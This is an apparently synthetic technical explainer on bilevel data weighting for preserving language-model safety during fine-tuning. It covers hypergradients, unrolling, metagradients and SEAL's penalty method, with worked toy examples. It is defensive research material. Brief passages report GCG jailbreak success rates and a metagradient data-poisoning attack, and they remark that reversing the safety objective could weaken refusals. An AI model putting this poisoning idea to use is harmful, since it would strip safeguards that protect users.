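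Hu and colleagues trained the network on SST2 data, then used it without further training to weight unseen SST2 data and data from AGNEWS, a news-classification task.

| Selector | Data it weights | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free numbers | SST2 | 1.20 | 93.69% |
| Network | SST2 | 1.70 | 93.69% |
| Network trained on SST2 | Unseen SST2 | 2.50 | 93.23% |
| Network trained on SST2 | AGNEWS | 2.80 | 89.20% |
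| Free numbers | AGNEWS | 1.10 | 89.10% |

On the data it learned from, the network does about as well as free numbers. The difference of 0.5 points is five answers in 1,000, close to the variation between runs. When the network is transferred to AGNEWS, the harmful score is 1.7 points higher than with free numbers learned there, and accuracy is no lower. Ordinary fine-tuning on AGNEWS gave a harmful score of 30.70, so the transferred weights keep most of the benefit.

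AGNEWS is an easy test of transfer, though. In both tasks the model sorts short texts into a few categories, and in Hu and colleagues' standard setup the harmful examples for both come from BeaverTails. A network could separate benign from harmful examples by format alone, without learning much about harm. A customer dataset of long answers to chemistry questions would be a harder test, because its benign examples would look like the harmful ones.

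Once the network stops learning, it also has the weakness of any other text classifier. It was trained on how examples affected one model, but it scores a new dataset from the text alone. An attacker who could query it might find harmful examples that it scores highly, whereas weights learned as a separate number for each example depend on the losses on the new data.

### When the model can fit every example

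The one-parameter model could not fit both of its fine-tuning examples, but a large language model may be able to fit all of its own. This ability, called interpolation, causes a problem for data weights.

Suppose that no loss can be negative and that some parameters $\theta$ give every fine-tuning example a loss of zero. If all the weights are positive, the weighted loss is zero only when every individual loss is zero. The set of best models is therefore

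$$\{\theta:\ \ell(\theta;z^1)=\dots=\ell(\theta;z^N)=0\}$$

whatever the positive weights are. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.000001 leaves this set as it was. Only a weight of exactly zero removes an example's condition and lets in models that do not fit that example.

Adding a second parameter to the earlier model shows the difference. Let the benign example have loss $(\theta_1-1)^2$, the harmful example $\theta_2^2$ and the safety example $(\theta_2-1)^2$. Training can now fit the benign and harmful examples separately. With any positive weights, however small, the solution is $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, and the safety loss is 1. If the harmful example has zero weight, $\theta_2$ can take any value, including the safe value of 1, so the lowest possible safety loss drops to 0.

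Stopping training early gives a different result. Suppose the model starts with its safety training intact, at $\theta_2=1$, and learns by gradient descent with a step size of 0.05. Each step multiplies $\theta_2$ by $1-0.1w$, where $w$ is the harmful example's weight. The table shows the safety loss after different numbers of steps.

| Weight on the harmful example | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps |
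|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A weight ten times smaller delays the damage by a factor of ten. Whether that is good enough depends on how long training continues.

### Infinite selector values and the theorems that need them

The softmax of finite numbers is never exactly zero, so even an algorithm that solved the inner problem perfectly could not remove any example. *A Unified Understanding of Offline Data Selection and Online Self-refining Generation* (Xiao and Chen, 2025), an earlier version of the Xiao and colleagues paper, lets the selector values be plus or minus infinity. Setting $\omega_i=-\infty$ gives example $i$ a weight of exactly zero. The earlier version introduces infinite values as notation, but its results depend on them. One theorem states that every example incompatible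 with the trusted set gets zero weight, which is impossible with finite values.

Theorem 1 in the later version restates the earlier result that bilevel selection beats mixing when $\rho$, the share on the fine-tuning loss, exceeds $\rho_c$. The proof has three steps. Here, $v_*$ is the lowest trusted-set loss any model can reach.

1. At least one fine-tuning example is compatible with the trusted set, meaning that some model fits it perfectly and also reaches $v_*$. Bilevel selection can put all its weight on that example, so its best solution reaches $v_*$.
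2. Suppose the best mixed model also reached $v_*$. Its fine-tuning loss would be at least $\Delta_{\text{val}}$, so its mixed loss would be at least $\rho\Delta_{\text{val}}+(1-\rho)v_*$.
3. A model that fits the whole fine-tuning set has a mixed loss of $(1-\rho)(v_*+\Delta_{\text{sft}})$. This is lower than the bound in step 2 exactly when $\rho>\rho_c$, so above the threshold the best mixed model cannot reach $v_*$.

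Step 1 requires the compatible example, and step 3 requires a model that fits every fine-tuning example. Both $\Delta_{\text{val}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{sft}}$ are positive only because of the assumption that no model is optimal on both datasets.

Step 1 also needs infinite selector values. If they are finite, every example keeps some weight, so the exact inner solution must fit all the examples, and the best possible trusted-set loss is $v_*+\Delta_{\text{sft}}$. A mixture with $\rho$ below 1 always achieves a trusted-set loss at least this low, because otherwise the model in step 3 would have a lower mixed loss. The theorem's advantage therefore disappears if the selector values are finite and the inner problem is solved exactly.

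Xiao and Chen originally claimed that bilevel selection beats mixing for every $\rho$ above zero. A small example shows why the later version needs a threshold. Let the trusted-set loss be $|\theta-1|$. One fine-tuning example has loss $\theta$ for positive $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and a second has zero loss for $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and a rising loss outside that range. Here $\Delta_{\text{sft}}=1$, $\Delta_{\text{val}}=0.5$ and $\rho_c=2/3$. The loss for an equal mixture is minimized at $\theta=1$, where the trusted-set loss is zero, so bilevel selection cannot improve on it. The example depends on the sharp corner in $|\theta-1|$. With smooth losses, mixing usually moves the model slightly away from the trusted-set optimum at any positive $\rho$, but the difference shrinks as $\rho$ does.

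In Proposition 1, the second result from Xiao and colleagues described earlier, all the bilevel weight goes to the set $U$ of useful examples, those compatible with the trusted set, whereas mixing gives $U$ a share of $|U|/N$. The argument again starts from a model that fits everything. Such a model makes the lowest weighted loss zero, so the bilevel solution must have zero loss on every example with positive weight. That solution also reaches $v_*$, so each of those examples is useful by definition.

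The proposition requires both the fit-everything assumption and at least one useful example. It does not determine how the weight is spread within $U$. If a customer uploads 900 useful examples and 100 harmful ones, a solution that trains on a single useful example satisfies the proposition as well as one that trains on all 900.

### What happened in other deep networks

Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight to correct for training data whose proportions differ from those of the data the model will be used on. Researchers began to doubt whether it still worked once networks could fit their training sets completely.

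Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the network predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images it classified as dogs.

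The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which averages out much of the randomness. Even so, large differences in weight had no more effect than a change of seed.

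Byrd and Lipton found the same fading effect when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. This is their closest experiment to fine-tuning a chat model, but BERT only had to choose between two labels. A chat model writes whole answers, so a delay in learning harmful answers could matter more.

The theory behind these experiments comes from simpler, linear networks. The usual classification loss is never zero, since that would require a probability of exactly 1. A network that already classifies everything correctly can therefore keep lowering the loss by making its parameters larger. As the parameters grow, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the loss, and the boundary settles as far from them as possible. Its position then depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

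This also suggests why some kinds of regularization help. L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, so the network can no longer keep lowering every loss and must trade some examples off against others. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization and batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, each restored part of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They considered regularization an awkward remedy because the effect of the weights then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons.

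Later work has mostly explained the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a mathematical account of the fading effect and extended it to learned weights, as in bilevel methods. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect how well a model generalizes. They do this by changing the model's margin, which is the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples, and by balancing the training data against the data the model will be used on.

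### Why the weights can still matter in practice

Fine-tuning runs are short compared with Byrd and Lipton's 1,000 epochs. In Hu and colleagues' standard setup, the model makes 20 passes through 1,000 examples in batches of ten, or 2,000 steps. In the two-parameter model, 20 passes over an example at a hundredth of its normal weight would have the same effect as a fifth of a pass at full weight. This is less exact for a real model, because its examples share parameters and the Adam optimizer rescales the gradients.

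Weight decay, a form of L2 regularization, is probably too weak to explain much here. Hu and colleagues set it to 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.00001. If the decay acts directly on the parameters, as is usual with Adam, it shrinks them by about 0.2% over 2,000 steps.

Limited capacity could also keep a model from fitting everything. Hu and colleagues use LoRA with rank 32, which trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a parameter matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Even one such matrix has 262 trained numbers per example in a dataset of 1,000, and LoRA usually adapts many matrices, so the model may well be able to fit short classification answers. Capacity is a more plausible limit for SEAL's fine-tuning set, which has over 100,000 examples, many with long answers.

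The losses Xiao and colleagues report suggest that their models were far from fitting all the data. With offline bilevel selection, Llama-3-8B had a loss of 1.25 on RedOrca when BlueOrca was the trusted set, and 1.72 with the Anthropic HH data. If training stops with the loss this far above zero, their theorems imply little about the resulting model, but the weights can influence it more.

Training on safety data at the same time helps too. In the two-parameter model, adding the safety loss to the weighted harmful loss gives $(\theta_2-1)^2+w\theta_2^2$, which is lowest at $\theta_2=1/(1+w)$. The safety loss is then 0.11 for $w=0.5$ and 0.0001 for $w=0.01$, however long training lasts. The Bayesian Data Scheduler benefits from this because the customer receives the jointly trained model. But joint training helps only if the two datasets conflict. If the model can learn to refuse every prompt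 in the safety set and still comply with every harmful prompt in the fine-tuning set, the weights again have no effect on the exact solution.

Interpolation also limits when the weights can be learned. As the joint model fits the fine-tuning set, all the raw losses approach zero and so does the softmax update. Most of the separation between benign and harmful examples therefore has to happen early, while the harmful ones still have noticeably higher losses.

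Early errors in the weights also have lasting effects. In the two-parameter model, 20 steps at a weight of 0.5 leave a safety loss of 0.41, and setting the weight to zero afterwards does not repair the damage. For the identity form, Hu and colleagues prove that an error in the weights at step $t$ of $T$ contributes to the final error in proportion to $T-t$, so an error at the start contributes twice as much as the same error halfway through.

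Discarding low-ranked examples, as SEAL does, avoids most of these difficulties, because dropped examples have a weight of exactly zero however long the final training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also contrast weighting with removing examples from the training set. But removal makes ranking mistakes more serious, because the model learns nothing from a useful example below the cut-off, and a harmful example above it gets full weight.

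## Computing the effect of each weight on safety

Improving the data weights by gradient descent requires the hypergradient, the rate at which the safety loss changes as one example's weight increases. A data weight affects the safety loss only through training, so computing the hypergradient requires working out how the trained model would differ if that example had been given slightly more weight.

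### The hypergradient formula

Let $\sigma_i$ be the weight on example $i$, $\ell_i(\theta)$ its loss, and $F(\theta)$ the average loss on the safety set. At the inner solution $\theta^*$, the weighted gradients of the fine-tuning examples cancel:

$$\sum_k\sigma_k\nabla\ell_k(\theta^*)=0$$

If $\sigma_i$ increases slightly, example $i$ pulls harder and the solution shifts until the gradients cancel again. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\sigma_i$ gives the size of the shift:

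$$\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)+H\,\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\sigma_i}=0,\qquad H=\sum_k\sigma_k\nabla^2\ell_k(\theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the inner loss, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. Solving for the shift and multiplying by the safety gradient gives the hypergradient:

$$h_i=\frac{\partial F(\theta^*)}{\partial\sigma_i}=-\nabla F(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

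The example's gradient $\nabla\ell_i$, on the right, describes how training on the example pushes the model. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the model's parameters. The change is small in directions where the inner loss is steeply curved, because moving would raise the loss on the other examples, and large in directions where the inner loss is nearly flat. The safety gradient $\nabla F$ then determines whether the change raises or lowers the safety loss. A negative $h_i$ means that the example should get more weight, because that would lower the safety loss.

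If the algorithm learns selector values $\omega_i$ and turns them into weights $\sigma_i$ with the softmax, the derivative with respect to $\omega_i$ is $\sigma_i(h_i-\sum_k\sigma_kh_k)$. The softmax update in the Bayesian Data Scheduler has the same form, with the raw loss $\ell_i$ in place of $h_i$. At the exact inner solution, the weighted gradients cancel, so the sum is zero and the derivative is $\sigma_ih_i$.

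The formula comes from the implicit function theorem, which requires the inner gradient to be exactly zero and the Hessian to be invertible. Both conditions are doubtful for a large model. The formula also gives no reason to change any data weight if the model fits every fine-tuning example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero and so is every hypergradient. This happens at the exact solution in the earlier two-parameter model, even though the safety loss there is 1.

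### A one-parameter example

In a slightly different one-parameter model, let the benign example have loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+c$ and weight $w$, and the harmful example loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$ and weight $1-w$. The safety loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Setting the weighted gradient to zero gives

$$w(\theta-1)+(1-w)(\theta+1)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta^*=2w-1$$

With equal weights, $\theta^*=0$. At this point the safety gradient is −1, the Hessian is 1, the benign gradient is −1 and the harmful gradient is +1. The formula gives a hypergradient of −1 for the benign weight and +1 for the harmful one. Raising $w$ lowers the harmful weight by the same amount, so the derivative with respect to $w$ is −1 − 1 = −2, which means the benign weight should rise.

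Substituting $\theta^*$ into the safety loss confirms this. The loss becomes $2(w-1)^2$, with derivative $4(w-1)$, which is −2 at $w=0.5$.

The constant $c$ represents loss that training cannot remove, such as loss from unpredictable wording in the answer. Differentiating the benign loss eliminates $c$, so the hypergradient is −2 whether $c$ is 0 or 10, even though the benign example has by far the higher loss when $c$ is 10.

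### Avoiding the full inverse

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, note that the operations needed to invert a Hessian exactly often grow with the cube of the number of parameters. For this model, that is about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, which would take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ per second about 16 million years.

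LoRA makes the Hessian smaller, but it is still impractically large. If LoRA adapts 64 matrices with 262,000 trained parameters each, the Hessian takes up about 1.1 petabytes at four bytes per entry. It also changes whenever the model or the data weights change.

The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the safety gradient, which is the vector $q$ that solves $Hq=\nabla F$. The same $q$ works for every example, since $h_i=-q^\top\nabla\ell_i$. Standard solvers find $q$ using products of $H$ with a vector $v$. Automatic differentiation can compute such a product without forming $H$, by differentiating the dot product of $v$ and the inner gradient. According to *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023), the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

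One solver, conjugate gradient, improves an estimate of $q$ step by step, using one Hessian-vector product per step. Another approach replaces the inverse with the first terms of a Neumann series:

$$H^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^j$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a step size. Both methods store only a few vectors of the same length as $\theta$, regardless of how many iterations they run.

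Uneven curvature makes both methods harder to use. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The safety gradient is (1, 1) and one example's gradient is (1, −0.5). The exact hypergradient is −(0.1 − 5) = 4.9, so the example's weight should decrease. Almost all of this value comes from the flat direction. The steep direction makes the Neumann series converge only if $\alpha$ is below 0.2. With $\alpha=0.1$, one term is enough for the steep direction, but 100 terms recover only 63% of the inverse in the flat direction.

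Conjugate gradient would solve this small problem in two steps, but it also slows down when a large model's curvatures vary widely. Lorraine and colleagues chose the Neumann series because earlier work had found it more stable for neural networks.

### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach, unrolling, treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates through it. The program trains the model and saves its state after each step. It then works backwards from the final safety loss, adding up the effect of the data weights at each step.

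In the one-parameter example, suppose training starts at $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. With equal weights, $\theta$ stays at zero, but its derivative with respect to $w$ grows from zero. Each step multiplies the derivative by 0.9 and adds 0.2, so after $T$ steps it is $2(1-0.9^T)$. Multiplying this by the safety gradient of −1 gives the hypergradient, $-2(1-0.9^T)$.

| Steps | Hypergradient | Share of the exact value |
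|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 10% |
| 2 | −0.38 | 19% |
| 10 | −1.30 | 65% |
| 50 | −1.99 | 99% |

The Neumann series with $\alpha=0.1$ gives the same numbers. Lorraine and colleagues prove that, in general, unrolling $i$ steps around the inner solution is equivalent to taking the first $i$ terms of the series.

The two methods can disagree away from the inner solution, where unrolling is more useful for planning a short run. In the earlier two-parameter model, with a weight of 0.5 on the harmful example, the implicit formula gives a derivative of zero at the exact solution. Differentiating through the first 20 training steps gives 0.97, so lowering the harmful example's weight would improve safety. This derivative approaches zero as the run gets longer.

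The main drawback of unrolling is the memory it needs. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter, so a saved state holds three numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, saving every state of a 2,000-step run would take about 400 gigabytes with the LoRA set-up above and 192 terabytes when training all 8 billion parameters. For SEAL, Shen and colleagues chose a penalty method over implicit and unrolled methods because second derivatives need too much memory in large models.

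A program can save memory by differentiating through only a few steps, but Lorraine and colleagues warn that this can bias the hypergradient. The bias does little harm when it shrinks every hypergradient by the same factor, as in the one-parameter example, because a larger step size for the weights makes up for it. It matters more when it changes some examples' hypergradients relative to others.

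### Looking one step ahead

The shortest unrolling covers one training step. In the one-parameter example, a step from $\theta=0$ with learning rate 0.1 gives $\theta_1=0.2w-0.1$, so $\theta_1$ increases by 0.2 per unit increase in $w$. The estimated hypergradient at $w=0.5$ is −0.2, which has the correct sign but is a tenth of the exact value.

In general, looking one step ahead amounts to replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix times the learning rate $\alpha$:

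$$h_i\approx-\alpha\,\nabla F(\theta)^\top\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

The effect of an example's weight on safety reduces to a dot product between the example's gradient and the safety gradient, which requires no second derivatives. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also lowers the safety loss, so the example gains weight.

A program can avoid computing a gradient for every example by moving the model a short distance downhill on the safety loss and checking how each example's loss changes. In the one-parameter example, a step from 0 to 0.1 lowers the benign loss by 0.095 and raises the harmful loss by 0.105. Dividing by the step size of 0.1 gives −0.95 and 1.05, close to the exact values of −1 and +1. The constant $c$ cancels because it is in the benign loss both before and after the step.

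Using the identity matrix ignores curvature, though, and can give the hypergradient the wrong sign. In the example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the dot product is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which suggests giving the training example more weight. The exact hypergradient is 4.9, which means its weight should decrease. Training on it improves safety in the direction where the other data tightly constrain the model, but harms safety in the direction where the model can move freely. With $\alpha=0.1$, looking two steps ahead still gives the wrong sign, but looking three steps ahead gives the right one.

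### Scoring once or repeatedly

A developer can compute the dot products once, before training, or recompute them as the model changes, as Ren and colleagues did for images. Computing them once takes much less compute, which makes it practical for very large datasets.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, a one-time score. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compares each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers, so a high score means that training on the example probably makes unsafe answers more likely. They computed gradients for only the last four blocks of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Scoring the whole dataset took just over an hour on eight H100 chips.

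They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trained three other models on the rest. The table shows the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request.

| Model | All data | Filtered by a language-model judge | Filtered by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

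Gradient filtering also beat removing a random 20%, and scores on general, coding, maths and medical tests mostly stayed close to those from training on all the data. This is good evidence that even a crude estimate of the hypergradient contains information about safety that reading the text does not provide. But at least 30% of attacks still succeeded on each of these models. The comparison also did not include a bilevel method, so it does not show whether repeated scoring would have found better examples to remove.

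Curvature can change the order of the examples as well as the size of their scores, as the sign error in the two-parameter example shows. Ranking examples without predicting the size of each effect therefore does not justify ignoring curvature, although Reddy and colleagues argue that it does.

A one-time score also depends on the model that supplies the gradients. In a separate experiment, Reddy and colleagues studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They scored each code example by comparing its gradient with those of the models' harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a matched secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance is 50%. These gradients came from models already trained on the insecure code, but a filter that runs before training can use only the original model.

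*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety gradients mostly oppose task gradients, even for maths and code, and that the conflict is more evident when tracked across fine-tuning steps. If so, scores computed at the start of training may underestimate the harm that some examples do later.

One-time scores also don't show when to stop shifting weight. Suppose the safety loss in the one-parameter example were $\tfrac12(\theta-0.5)^2$. At equal weights, the benign example has the better dot product, so a filter might drop the harmful one. The trained model would then move from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=1$, leaving the safety loss unchanged at 0.125. An algorithm that recomputed the hypergradient as the weights changed would stop at $w=0.75$, where the safety loss is zero.

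The dot product assumes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses Adam. Adam scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so an example's effect on the model also depends on that scale. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, tested how much this matters. They trained a language model to write training texts, rewarding each text by the estimated effect of its weight on a chosen property of a second model. One goal was to make the changes in the second model's parameters form a small image of the number 67.

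The texts had the intended effects when the estimates were computed for Adam, even over a single training step, but not when they were computed for plain gradient descent. Estimating over more steps helped somewhat, and only estimates over 96 Adam steps produced a perfect image. Hiding an image in the parameters requires far more precision than separating harmful examples from benign ones, so a rougher estimate may be enough for a safety filter. Thrush and colleagues did not try a safety objective.

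### Better hypergradients at scale

Two groups showed in 2025 that differentiating through the training of language models is practical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) uses the term "metagradient" for the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any training setting, including data weights. Its algorithm, REPLAY, reduces the memory needed for unrolling by saving only some of the training states and recomputing the others as needed.

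REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments, saves the training state at the start of each, and repeats the division inside each segment as it works backwards. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and runs training $1+\log_kT$ times. With 2,000 steps and $k=45$, it stores about 90 states and runs training three times, which reduces storage for the LoRA set-up above from 400 gigabytes to about 18. The result is the exact derivative of the full run if the data order and all other random choices stay fixed.

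Exact derivatives are not always useful. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often produced infinite metagradients, because tiny changes in the settings had erratic effects on the final model. They used an image classifier to look for training set-ups that respond more smoothly. Wider networks, a different placement of batch normalization and a smaller scale for the final output all helped, with a small loss of accuracy.

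They then used metagradients to choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B from a pool of 270,679 examples. At each round, they estimated whether an extra copy of each example would lower the loss on a small target set, then added or removed copies of a random fraction of the examples accordingly. Training on the selected data gave 42.5% accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.2% for the whole pool. On BBH, a reasoning test, it gave 36.7%, compared with 35.2%. LESS, which selects data by gradient similarity, a simpler and less exact calculation, scored 41.8% on MMLU and 35.2% on BBH, or 0.7 and 1.5 points lower than the metagradient selection.

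The selection also showed signs of overfitting, which Engstrom and colleagues expected with so many counts to learn from a handful of target examples.

None of their applications had a safety objective. The closest was an attack that used metagradients to alter a small part of an image classifier's training data, which reduced the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. Someone could in principle use the same calculation to weaken a model's refusals by reversing the sign of the safety objective.

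In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-million-parameter network to score pretraining text. They computed its gradient by unrolling only two training steps. The derivative is exact for those two steps but misses any later effects. In the one-parameter example, two steps recover 19% of the full hypergradient. Calian and colleagues also tried one, four and eight steps, and found that two worked about as well as four or eight.

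That finding may not carry over to safety. Their outer loss measures how quickly a model learns data of the same kind as its training data, and corrupted text slows that learning straight away, whereas damage to refusals may take longer to show. They did make the two-step estimates cover more of training by averaging over eight 400-million-parameter models and restarting them periodically, so that the scoring network learned from models at different stages.

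Training the scoring network took about 58% of the computation needed to train one model with a billion parameters. Filtering with it saved up to 46.6% of the computation needed to reach the same performance, so the method reduces total computation only when the network is reused for several models. In a separate trial, Calian and colleagues applied the method to supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on 27-billion-parameter models. Fitting the calculation into memory was difficult but feasible.

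Calian and colleagues allow any outer loss in principle, but they did not test a safety objective either. In one fine-tuning experiment, they used human-curated conversations as the held-out data, and the network learned to favour forums, question-and-answer sites and podcasts. A set of refusals could replace those conversations without changing the algorithm, but it is not yet known whether the resulting weights would keep a model safe.

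### Treating fine-tuning as a black box

All the methods so far need derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) avoids them by changing a weight, fine-tuning again and comparing the two models. Its method, LeGo-BiO, estimates how the trained parameters move with the weight by dividing the difference between the two models' parameters by the change in the weight. It then multiplies this estimate by the safety gradient.

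In the one-parameter example, fine-tuning with $w=0.5$ gives $\theta=0$ and fine-tuning with $w=0.6$ gives $\theta=0.2$. So $\theta$ changes at a rate of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and multiplying this by the safety gradient of −1 gives the exact hypergradient of −2. Using the difference between the two safety losses, 0.5 and 0.32, would give a less accurate estimate of −1.8. LeGo-BiO is more accurate because it uses the known gradient of the safety loss and estimates only how the model responds to the weight.

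The drawback is that this method needs many training runs. LeGo-BiO changes the weights one at a time because changing them all at once would not show which weight had which effect. One round of updates for $d$ weights therefore requires fine-tuning $d+1$ models, or 1,001 models for 1,000 individually weighted examples. Random variation between runs also makes the estimates noisier, especially when an example has little effect on the model.

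In their language-model experiment, Qiu and colleagues therefore learned only two weights, one for all the responses people preferred and one for all those they rejected. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using rank-8 LoRA, and each round required three fine-tuned models. The held-out set contained only preferred responses, so the weight on the preferred group should rise.

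Qiu and colleagues compared LeGo-BiO with AmIGO, SOBA and MA-SOBA, which all estimate the implicit hypergradient from derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. AmIGO took five steps on the model and five on the linear system $Hq=\nabla F$ for each update of the data weights. SOBA takes one of each, and MA-SOBA adds a moving average to reduce noise. LeGo-BiO reached a training loss comparable to the other three methods' losses. LeGo-BiO and AmIGO converged much faster than SOBA and MA-SOBA, which the researchers attribute to solving the inner problem more accurately.

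The comparison plots training loss without giving final values, and it does not measure how often the models refuse harmful requests. The task was also much easier than finding harmful examples in an unlabelled dataset, because people had already sorted the responses into two groups. A developer with those labels could drop the rejected group.

LeGo-BiO is only partly a black-box method, because it needs the parameters of every fine-tuned model and the gradient of the safety loss with respect to them, though not the fine-tuning loss. A provider has access to both, but a customer who can only send prompts to the finished model could not use LeGo-BiO to check their own data.

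## The first-order penalty method used on language models

SEAL avoids second derivatives by training two copies of the model and comparing their losses. The reference model trains only on the weighted fine-tuning set, and the joint model trains on both that set and the safety set. SEAL replaces each example's hypergradient with the example's loss under the joint model minus its loss under the reference model. The method is called "first-order" because computing this difference requires only losses and gradients.

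### From two problems to one objective

For any given weights, a model $\theta$ either solves the inner problem or falls short of solving it. Shen and colleagues measure the shortfall as the model's weighted loss minus the lowest weighted loss that any model could reach:

$$p(\omega,\theta)=G(\omega,\theta)-\min_{\theta'}G(\omega,\theta')$$

Here $G(\omega,\theta)$ is the loss that the inner problem minimizes, the weighted sum over the fine-tuning set divided by $N$. The penalty $p$ is zero if $\theta$ solves the inner problem and positive otherwise. Shen and colleagues do not require it to be zero. They add it to the average safety loss $F(\theta)$ and minimize over the weights and the model together:

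$$\min_{\omega,\theta}\ (1-\gamma)\,F(\theta)+\gamma\,p(\omega,\theta)$$

The penalty strength $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is small, a model can score well by fitting the safety set but not the fine-tuning data. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, a poor fit to the fine-tuning data is penalized more heavily, and the solution approaches that of the original bilevel problem. $\gamma$ affects the solution only through the ratio $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$.

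Updating $\theta$ is straightforward because the minimum inside the penalty does not depend on $\theta$. But it does depend on the weights, since changing a weight changes both the weighted loss and the model that minimizes it. Danskin's theorem makes it possible to ignore the change in the model. At a minimum, a small change in the model leaves the loss the same to first order, so only the direct effect of the weight counts:

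$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma_i}\,\min_{\theta'}\sum_k\sigma_k\,\ell(\theta';z^k)=\ell(\hat\theta;z^i)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model that minimizes the weighted loss, which the reference copy approximates. The derivative of the whole objective with respect to $\sigma_i$ is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma}{N}\big(\ell(\theta;z^i)-\ell(\hat\theta;z^i)\big)$$

which is the loss gap times a constant.

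We can check the theorem on the one-parameter example from the previous section. The benign example has loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+c$ and weight $w$, the harmful example has loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$ and weight $1-w$, and the safety loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. The lowest weighted loss is $2w(1-w)+cw$, and its derivative at $w=0.5$ is $c$. At this weight, the best model is $\hat\theta=0$, where the benign loss exceeds the harmful loss by $(\tfrac12+c)-\tfrac12=c$. This difference equals the derivative, as the theorem predicts.

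Shen and colleagues assume that the theorem's conditions hold. These conditions can fail if several models minimize the weighted loss equally well but differ in how well they fit individual examples. Raising one example's weight then favours the models that fit it best, so the minimum loss has no single derivative with respect to the weights at that point.

The loss gap is closely related to the exact hypergradient $h_i$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the joint model is close to the reference copy. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero, and leaving out the constant $1/N$, gives

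$$\theta-\hat\theta\approx-\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,H^{-1}\nabla F,\qquad \ell(\theta;z^i)-\ell(\hat\theta;z^i)\approx\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,h_i$$

Training both copies to convergence has the same effect as inverting the Hessian, so the inverse is never computed explicitly. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, looking one step ahead gave the wrong sign, but the loss gap has the right sign once both copies have converged. If training stops before the copies have moved far in the flat direction, the gap has the same kind of error as a Neumann series with too few terms.

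### Updating two models and the weights

Algorithm 1 in the SEAL paper starts both copies from the safety-trained model and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw one example from the safety set and one from the fine-tuning set. In practice these are batches.
2. Move the joint model downhill on $1-\gamma$ times the safety loss plus $\gamma$ times the weighted fine-tuning loss.
3. Move the reference copy downhill on the weighted fine-tuning loss alone.
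4. Change the selector values by $-\alpha$ times the loss gap times $\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$, where $j$ is the fine-tuning example and $\alpha$ is a step size.

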